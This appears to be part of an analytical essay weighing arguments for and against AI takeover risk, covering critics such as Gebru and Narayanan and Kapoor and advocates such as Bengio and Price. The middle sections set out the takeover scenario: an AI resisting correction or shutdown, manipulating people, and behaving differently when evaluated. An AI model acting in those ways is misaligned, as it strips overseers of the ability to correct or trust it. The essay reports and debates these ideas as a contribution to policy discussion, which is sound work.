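Gebru and colleagues wrote in their reply to the pause letter that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The worry applies to everyday language as much as to superintelligence. If a newspaper reports that an algorithm refused a family's benefits, readers may not ask which ministry bought the algorithm. Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". She was referring to the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries.

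The fullest version of the argument comes from Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University and the guest on the May 2026 podcast. Sanders had compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked for an international treaty. Maréchal answered that nobody in arms control talks as if the bombs had agency. Governments decide how many to make and whether to use them. She said that talk of superintelligence attributes all agency to an imagined future being and leaves out the people who build AI, deploy it and profit from it.

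The clips she and the hosts played don't support this very well. In one, Sanders says that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" are building a runaway train. In another, Krueger says that AI agents are autonomous because companies design them that way. Bender conceded that Krueger sounds as if he is holding the companies to account, but thought this made him more misleading. Amodei, too, writes in his November essay that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

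Nor does saying that a machine acts by itself have to excuse anyone. When a dog bites a visitor, the dog did the biting, and the owner pays. Responsibility slips away only if people treat independent behavior as a defense, which a company could certainly try by calling its product's conduct unforeseeable. The remedy would be a law that makes builders answer for what their systems do, and both Gebru's side and many people who fear loss of control could support it. (Whether the machines could ever have aims in the sense that the takeover scenario needs is a technical question.)

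Sanders is an awkward case for this argument, since he is critical of the industry and wants a pause. Maréchal says he distrusts the technology companies and has mistaken effective altruists for allies because they are quarreling with the right wing of the technology world. Her explanation implies that the people who warn of extinction and much of the industry are opponents. She also said that effective altruists are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. If so, a movement is buying influence, which also deserves scrutiny but is a different charge from the one about companies.

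### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have tried to explain where talk of doom and utopia comes from. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass ours and transform the world, while cosmists hope intelligence will spread through space. The rationalists are a mostly online community devoted to clearer thinking, and many of its members worry about AI.

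Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply the motive for building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do most of what people can. They trace the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and this movement harms marginalized groups and centralizes power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". DAIR's reply to the pause letter had already pointed out a footnote that listed eugenics among things that are only "potentially catastrophic". Torres adds that effective altruists and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, have nearly the same vision of the future. If so, their public quarrel is about how to reach it.

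Where an idea came from is poor evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, yet critics of biased algorithms rightly use correlation. The label also fits some people badly. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* cautions that not everyone who works on AI holds these views. Max Tegmark said on Sanders's panel that he wanted the benefits of AI without superintelligence, so it is implausible that he is using safety as cover for building it.

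One part of the thesis does not depend on the genealogy. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports the argument that nobody can design a system to be safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers test a bridge against a stated load, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no such figure. People who fear AGI could accept this argument, and some of them say much the same.

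### The same charge from left and right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, makes the accusation of regulatory capture from the other political side. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

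The dispute grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development in the first part of his essay. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, and that he wanted product liability rather than official approval to discipline them. Within days, writers on the left had also attacked Amodei. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public.

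In November Amodei proposed legislation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits by evaluators placed inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. The government might also be able to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, and saw this as an admission that the builders don't trust themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted VandeHei and Allen and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

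Sacks and his opponents both make this charge, but their agreement doesn't show that it is sound, because they share a suspicion and neither has added much evidence for it. Noah and Karpf conclude that governments should regulate without deferring to the companies on how, while Sacks concludes that there should be no approval regime at all. Sacks also has interests of his own, as an investor who advocates for startups.

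The plan would restrict the leading companies in one respect, since only a company with a very strong model would have to wait before using it to build another. But audits and resident evaluators would burden small companies more than large ones, if the law covered small companies at all. Karpf's objection is about enforcement. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, with the supervision of banks. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it. The November plan partly answers this objection because it includes the power to block training.

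### What a motive can settle

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and unconstructive. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023). Price had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Connelly was its director, so they had a stake in the matter. They argued that anyone who raises an alarm will face attacks on their character from people with something to lose, and that good institutions filter out this noise "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

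Price and Connelly use the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The danger depended on how cold affected the rubber, which nobody could have learned by asking what the engineers stood to gain. Price and Connelly admit that the parallel is loose, since those engineers had designed the part that failed and AGI was not about to launch.

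The exception they allow matters more than they suggest, because most people can't examine an advanced model and have to rely on what others say it can do. If the only source is the company selling it, the company's motive affects how far to trust the claim, and Bender and Hanna's complaint about undisclosed data is fair. The suspicion weakens when people without a product say the same thing. Many professors signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Hinton had left Google by then. Gebru and colleagues had anticipated something like this, describing academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Comparing how often professors with and without industry money signed could test this, but they give no figures.

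Some critics look at companies' conduct instead of their motives. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that industry leaders who believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centers at once. Sacks's advice to slow down without conditions and Karpf's remark that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale follow the same logic. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only lets a less careful rival take the lead, so it should ask for a rule that binds everyone. Both a sincere company and one that hoped to freeze the market while it was ahead would ask for such a rule.

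The history of other industries slightly favors the AI companies. Tobacco and oil firms spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, unlike a business that volunteers that its product might kill everyone. But AI companies do follow the old pattern when they are sued over documented harms. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, yet the company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A company risks less by warning about the future than by admitting fault in court. This contrast seems to me the critics' best evidence, though they seldom use it.

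Records could settle the capture charge, unlike the others. Lobbying disclosures and drafts of bills would show whether companies ask in private for the limits they request in public. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from large models, is a partial test. Hanna complains that it crowded out bills on discrimination and labor, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Guest lists would also help. By Bender and Hanna's count, one of the nine AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 dealt entirely with existential risk, but the capture charge depends on who had seats at the other eight. If the companies have been trying to write their own rules, they had made little progress by September 2026, when ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

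## Reasons for doubting the takeover scenario

Some skeptics leave the companies' motives aside and argue that an AI takeover is simply very unlikely. Most of them accept part of the case for it and doubt a particular step. Swoboda and colleagues set out that case, which they draw mainly from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in roughly this order:

1. People can rarely specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
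2. Whatever goal it ends up with, a capable system has reason to pursue instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any other. It will try to keep running, gather resources, improve its own abilities and keep its goal unchanged.
3. If it can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes it better at the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this runaway process, an "intelligence explosion", in 1965.
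4. People find that the system is not doing what they meant, and try to correct it or shut it down. It resists, because either would keep it from its goal.
5. By now it is a superintelligence, so it can foresee and defeat their attempts.

Some of these steps matter more than others. Without an intelligence explosion, superintelligence might still arrive slowly through ordinary research, and people would have longer to prepare. But if capable systems had no tendency to resist correction, or if people could always overpower them, there would be no takeover.

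### Whether a machine would resist

Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 El País interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Humans have it because their ancestors competed for status and survival. A machine has no such ancestors, so it would lack the urge unless someone built it in.

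The usual reply is that a system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Having a task to finish gives it a reason to resist, because it can't finish the task afterwards. It could also understand human values without sharing them, as a good con artist understands a victim's. However, the reply depends on the system pursuing its goal single-mindedly, which trained systems may not do. Argument alone can't settle this, but recorded misbehavior by AI agents has begun to provide evidence.

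Some writing about AI risk does depend on attributing human psychology to machines. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the assumptions behind predictions about technology, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. A considerable proportion linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, and tended to assume this would happen. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". The criticism is fair to those papers. But a chess program can defend its king without having feelings, and none of the five steps above requires consciousness either, so the criticism does not apply to them.

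### Physical limits and checkpoints

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in Noema magazine in July 2023, accepts superintelligence for the sake of argument and asks how it would kill everyone. Its authors are Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

Richards and colleagues begin by arguing that superior intelligence does not decide which species die out. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species destroys another, it competes for the same resources, hunts it, or ruins its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI does none of these. People supply its electricity and chips,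 and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people.

AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centers and the logistics connecting them all ran themselves. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so the authors expect this to take a long time, and every major stage, which they call a checkpoint, would give people a chance to stop. AI could also kill on a huge scale if governments gave it autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. People could refuse to build such weapons, which would be dangerous even if the AI controlling them were unintelligent.

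Richards and colleagues grant that extinction by a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility", and they want some research on it to continue. But they object to ranking this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, data centers, money or politics that AI depends on. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that an intelligence explosion would need long, accelerating growth. He points out that transistors are getting harder to shrink and that research yields less for the same effort. The review shows that authors seldom considered physical limits, but not that these limits would prevent a takeover. It also covers only papers listed in two large databases in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues admit that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Many people who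 worry about AI do too, so the review may have missed good arguments on both sides.

AI's dependence on people for physical work is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against loss of control, because an AI could depend on people and still control them. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and win people over with persuasive messages or fake identities. If so, it could pay people to do the physical work or trick them into doing it, and humanity would survive without being in charge. Richards and colleagues propose to counter manipulation with education and software, like the defenses people already use against phishing. These seem weak against a system assumed to be far more persuasive than any human swindler.

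Swoboda and colleagues rebuild this line of thought as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. They also draw on the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one", and on Eric Schmidt of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn it off. (Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.) The argument has three premises:

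1. A superintelligence could come to threaten humanity only by way of several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.

It follows that people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

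Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the decision whether to build a superintelligence comes too late. A superintelligence could gain weapons by hacking, copy itself onto many networks, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but doubt that people would recognize when they had reached that point. Models have developed new abilities unexpectedly, and tools for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in 2023, when much less money was at stake than there would be later.

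Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for that pause. His affiliation matters because the paper presents the pause letter as a practical use of a checkpoint, but readers can inspect the premises themselves.

The objection to the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Anything that outdoes people at nearly every mental task will presumably outplan them too, but that does not show how planning would make up for a lack of robots or chip factories, which was the original point in Noema. The doubt about the first checkpoint is better founded because it rests on how companies have behaved. Besides, the Noema argument concludes only that people *can* prevent a takeover, so someone terrified of superintelligence could agree with every premise and still expect people to decide badly.

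### Human frailty

A related argument is that the danger comes from people. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, responding to the extinction statement in 2023, blamed many risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others expect any AI disaster to develop slowly from existing problems, or to result from someone misusing a system that follows its instructions exactly. The Dutch benefits scandal fits this view well, since much of the damage came from a harsh rule and the officials who enforced it.

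Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here covers carelessness, ignorance and selfishness, in organizations as well as individuals. In slightly shortened form the premises are:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
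4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.

The conclusion is that little such spending is needed.

The paper objects mainly to the last premise. Society can work on more than one thing, and finding out which frailties matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. The paper also casts doubt on the first premise, because researchers who never meet could each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender might count this lack of coordination as a frailty too, but then every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the advice to reduce it becomes almost empty. This is a good objection, because the argument is useful only with a list of specific frailties, and someone would then have to check whether that list covers the worst cases.

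Swoboda and colleagues add that people may get only one chance with a superintelligence, and may be too frail to manage it. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that one of them must be badly wrong, and Swoboda and colleagues suggest that such uncertainty may call for drastic steps. This argument is less convincing, because the disagreement would be just as wide if Hinton were the one in error, and drastic steps would then be a mistake.

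### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the takeover scenario. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over several decades.

They expect this to be slow because a better AI method changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains took about 40 years, by which time owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical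 software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even everyday use can be lighter than the number of users suggests. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

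Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption would give people time to notice trouble. They also make a separate argument about control, which distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people would lose control only if capable systems acquired power and then used it against them. They say that those who fear superintelligence have little hope of keeping such systems from acquiring power, and so concentrate on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let systems become very capable but limit their power. Engineers can already do this by giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, or halting it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, as stock exchanges do with trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human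 work to consist of this kind of supervision.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the Midas problem. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. But a system might behave well until it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a trial period removes only the machines that misbehave during it, not those that wait until they have power.

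In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative" precisely. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true size is zero and more research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether one will happen in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid risk. Their definition is more useful than calling a risk made up, but it doesn't by itself justify neglecting the risk, because astronomers could also have found that the asteroid was going to hit.

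The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in institutions is mixed. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where neither the market nor regulators kept companies in check, partly because harms are so hard to trace to a product. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which would include the checkpoint that Richards and colleagues consider most alarming.

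Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project reject most of this. They wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI. The project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that risks classified as speculative can be given low priority. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make the technology normal.

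The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. He called their essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. In May 2026 they replied in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay, that their case about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They want governments to strengthen society's defenses, and they consider restrictions on the release of models costly and easy to get around. Slow adoption also seems to offer no protection against an AI system that escaped its developers, since nobody would have to adopt it, so safety would depend entirely on those defenses.

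Narayanan (2026) was more explicit about the limits of the idea in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July. The idea holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but did not think it would lead automatically to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however well designed it is. And no intelligence could precisely forecast the weather a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

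Narayanan also said that a world in which AI systems owned and ran companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity even if the systems were well aligned, and that preventing it would take "a lot of hard work", including politics. In 2025 the two authors had expected market forces to be the main way of keeping people in control, with regulation in support. The later position is easier to defend, but it implies that institutions could fail to preserve human control.

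### Capabilities in 2025 and 2026

Skeptics have often pointed out that the developments the takeover scenario requires have not happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), dated November 30, 2025, made this case at length shortly before the evidence began to change. It said that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness" or misalignment that developers could not fix. It also said that people had conceived every major advance in the design of AI models, and that attempts at self-improvement leveled off after one or two rounds.

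Two of El Louadi's charts are poor evidence even for 2025. One shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that already assumes smooth improvement, so it could not have shown one. The other compares research spending, which rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 percent have to level off as models approach it, whatever happens to their other abilities.

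The claims about what AI cannot do have held up poorly. As late as July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great creative leaps of human science, apart perhaps from a few examples in narrow fields. Leading models have since proved famous open conjectures. Behind the remark was a distinction based on whether a computer or a person can check the answer. Narayanan expects AI to do best where they can, and this is holding up better, since proofs are among the most checkable kinds of work.

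AI also does a growing share of AI research, though its skill at the parts that require judgment is harder to measure. In July Narayanan described a test that gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have already worked on and written up but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer. The human judges have thought about the same problem for months. Even if people still invent every new kind of model, as El Louadi says, AI's share of the work is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a passive product of human choices.

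It is much less clear whether this amounts to an intelligence explosion, partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Narayanan described two extremes. At one, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design or training data, a program tests them, and the company keeps those that work. Researchers have had simpler systems of this kind for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. A company could truthfully announce that it had achieved the first without being close to the second, and only the second resembles what Good described.

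None of this is strong evidence about motive. Proving a theorem on request shows that a model has great ability, but not how it would respond if someone tried to switch it off. The theorems also don't weaken the argument in Noema, because an AI system still can't mine copper or run a chip factory without people.

The doubts about diffusion have held up best, and they never depended on weak models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. In the July keynote, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also pointed to software engineering, where agents have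 spread fastest. Agents speed up writing code, but that was perhaps a third of the job, and someone still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. In May 2026 Thompson observed that employment and wages were still rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, such as radiology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent.

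## The case for working on a risk before it can be documented

An unlikely disaster can still be worth preparing for. People who put long-term risk first usually admit that they have no past AI takeover to cite as evidence. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has written that arguments about unprecedented events "must be theoretical in nature" and that nobody can verify guesses about their timing. The passage appears in an MIT Technology Review article that Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

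People who want work on a risk to start before it can be documented give four reasons: nobody can learn from a mistake that no one survives, preparation takes years, everyone is at risk, and few researchers have worked on the problem. These reasons don't depend on one another. The best-known joint statement of the case is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Its 25 authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as well as many computer scientists.

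### No learning from the first case

Most safety rules follow accidents. The arrest of Robert Williams did him real harm, but he could still sue afterwards and the police department could still change its rules, which would be impossible after extinction. A permanent loss of control might leave people alive but unable to correct the mistake. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could lose control of autonomous systems "irreversibly", so they want society to prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize".

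Many documented harms are also irreversible for the people who suffer them, as a suicide is for the family. The extreme case differs because no one else could learn from it, so the usual cycle of investigation, lawsuit and reform would never begin.

Two days after the extinction statement appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that people would see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected a long series of merely annoying and grumpy machines before any murderous ones. Events have partly supported Schneier's view. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

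Researchers can study a failure like that, so they have some evidence to work from. But they can learn about a large failure from a small one only if the more capable system fails in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues point out that advanced systems, like humans, might behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A system that did this well would give little warning, and the irreversibility argument is strongest for such systems.

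### Preparation takes years

Warnings also help only if there is time to act on them. In the 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to set up, and that nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Governments that wait until the danger is plain may have no agency with the staff or powers to act on the evidence. Bengio repeated the point to AFP in September 2026: "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place."

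Technical safety work also takes time. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies cannot solve the open problems of safety just by training bigger models, which is how they have made AI more capable. One problem is oversight, because a more capable system can produce more convincing false answers. Another is testing, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training.

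Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks fixing their security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If both estimates are right, companies that start on security only when superintelligence looks close could finish too late.

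The obvious objection is that nobody could have written good rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars rests on the same thought. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a set of questions and answers from 2023, admits to having once thought "exactly like this". Bengio's answer is that ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users, so AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He adds that people have proposed controls on dangerous technologies without knowing their final form, including atomic power in the 1910s, and that rules on biological agents can work without naming each germ. (Ng had softened a little by then as well. He told MIT Technology Review in June 2023 that he was keeping an open mind, though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.)

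This is a good answer for general measures such as licensing, audits and incident reports, which don't depend much on how a system works. It is weaker for technical research, since a method that works on today's models may be useless for their successors. Bengio acknowledges the difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change.

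Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma with rules that take effect when AI reaches set levels of capability. Strict requirements would apply automatically if progress were fast and relax if it slowed, so a government that prepared too early would lose little. They go further, asserting without a calculation that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That is easy to believe for a reporting rule but less obvious for the power to halt development, which they also want governments to have, because a needless halt would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

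### Everyone is at risk

Frederike Kaltheuner asks "Whose extinction?", and the literal answer includes the groups already suffering harm. A Jordanian family wrongly denied a cash grant by an algorithm is as exposed to a global catastrophe as the programmer who wrote the formula, and has less chance of influencing whether it happens.

Bengio has increasingly made this an argument about power. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he complained that a small group in a handful of countries was making decisions about AI, and said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He asked that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. He also told the council that the race between companies threatens every nation, and that none of the council's members would choose this threat or could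 contain it alone.

On this view, a person who has never used AI still has a claim against the companies that take risks with it. The 2024 essay frames this claim in terms of rights, arguing that people's future well-being and their ability to control their own future "are human rights that also need to be defended."

The scale argument only partly answers Kaltheuner's complaint. It shows that marginalized people, who are among the eight billion, have a stake in preventing catastrophe, but not how they would rank that against other priorities. A policy made in their name can still ignore what they ask for. Bengio's demand for shared decisions partly addresses this, but if poor communities had a real say in priorities, they might well put problems at the benefits office ahead of superintelligence.

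### Few people worked on it

The last of the four arguments is that one more researcher will probably add little to a problem thousands of people already work on, but may find important questions that no one has tried to answer in a problem almost nobody studies. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

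Some of that third would pay for work that the AI ethics community has long wanted, rather than for preventing a takeover, because the article's list of research problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The 1 to 3 percent figure also does not show that safety was more neglected than documented harms, because the article gives no comparable figure for research on those harms.

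The advantage of working on a neglected problem is also temporary. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million, or US$216 million, to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI. With that much money available, researchers should make the easiest discoveries quickly, which weakens the case for adding another researcher. Yet in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Hinton sees "a significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity and says people are "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to live with a superintelligence. His view is compatible with the new funding, because a field can grow fast and still be small relative to the problem it is working on.

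### Price's low bar

None of the four arguments gives a probability below which a risk can safely be ignored. Huw Price, whose first reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial used the Challenger disaster, returned to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The title is his suggested slogan for this principle, and he wants it to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation" so that readers will notice when an editor forgets it.

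Price takes an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one person who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In each case, who has to prove what depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Price concludes that those who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof, and calls *Nature*'s dismissal of it "little short of reckless". He stresses that he takes no side on whether the danger is real.

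Price then looks for an acceptable level of risk. NASA's managers told the Challenger inquiry that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price offers that rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

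The comparison is loose because a flight is a definite event and Price doesn't say what would correspond to it. It might be one new model or a year of development, and the total risk would be very different in each case. The principle also requires a much lower risk than his figure suggests. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts means 0.00007 expected deaths. To keep the expected loss that low with eight billion lives at stake, the chance would have to be about one in 114 trillion, which no test could establish.

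The principle is most convincing as a rule about what to study, where a low bar is sensible because a few research groups cost little. It is incomplete as a guide to priorities because false alarms also do harm, which Douglas's courtroom is meant to prevent. If officials divert money or legislative time to a danger that turns out not to be real, people with documented injuries wait longer. Price recognizes that resources are finite and recommends that one inclusive community address short-term and long-term risks together.

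### What a 1 percent risk is worth

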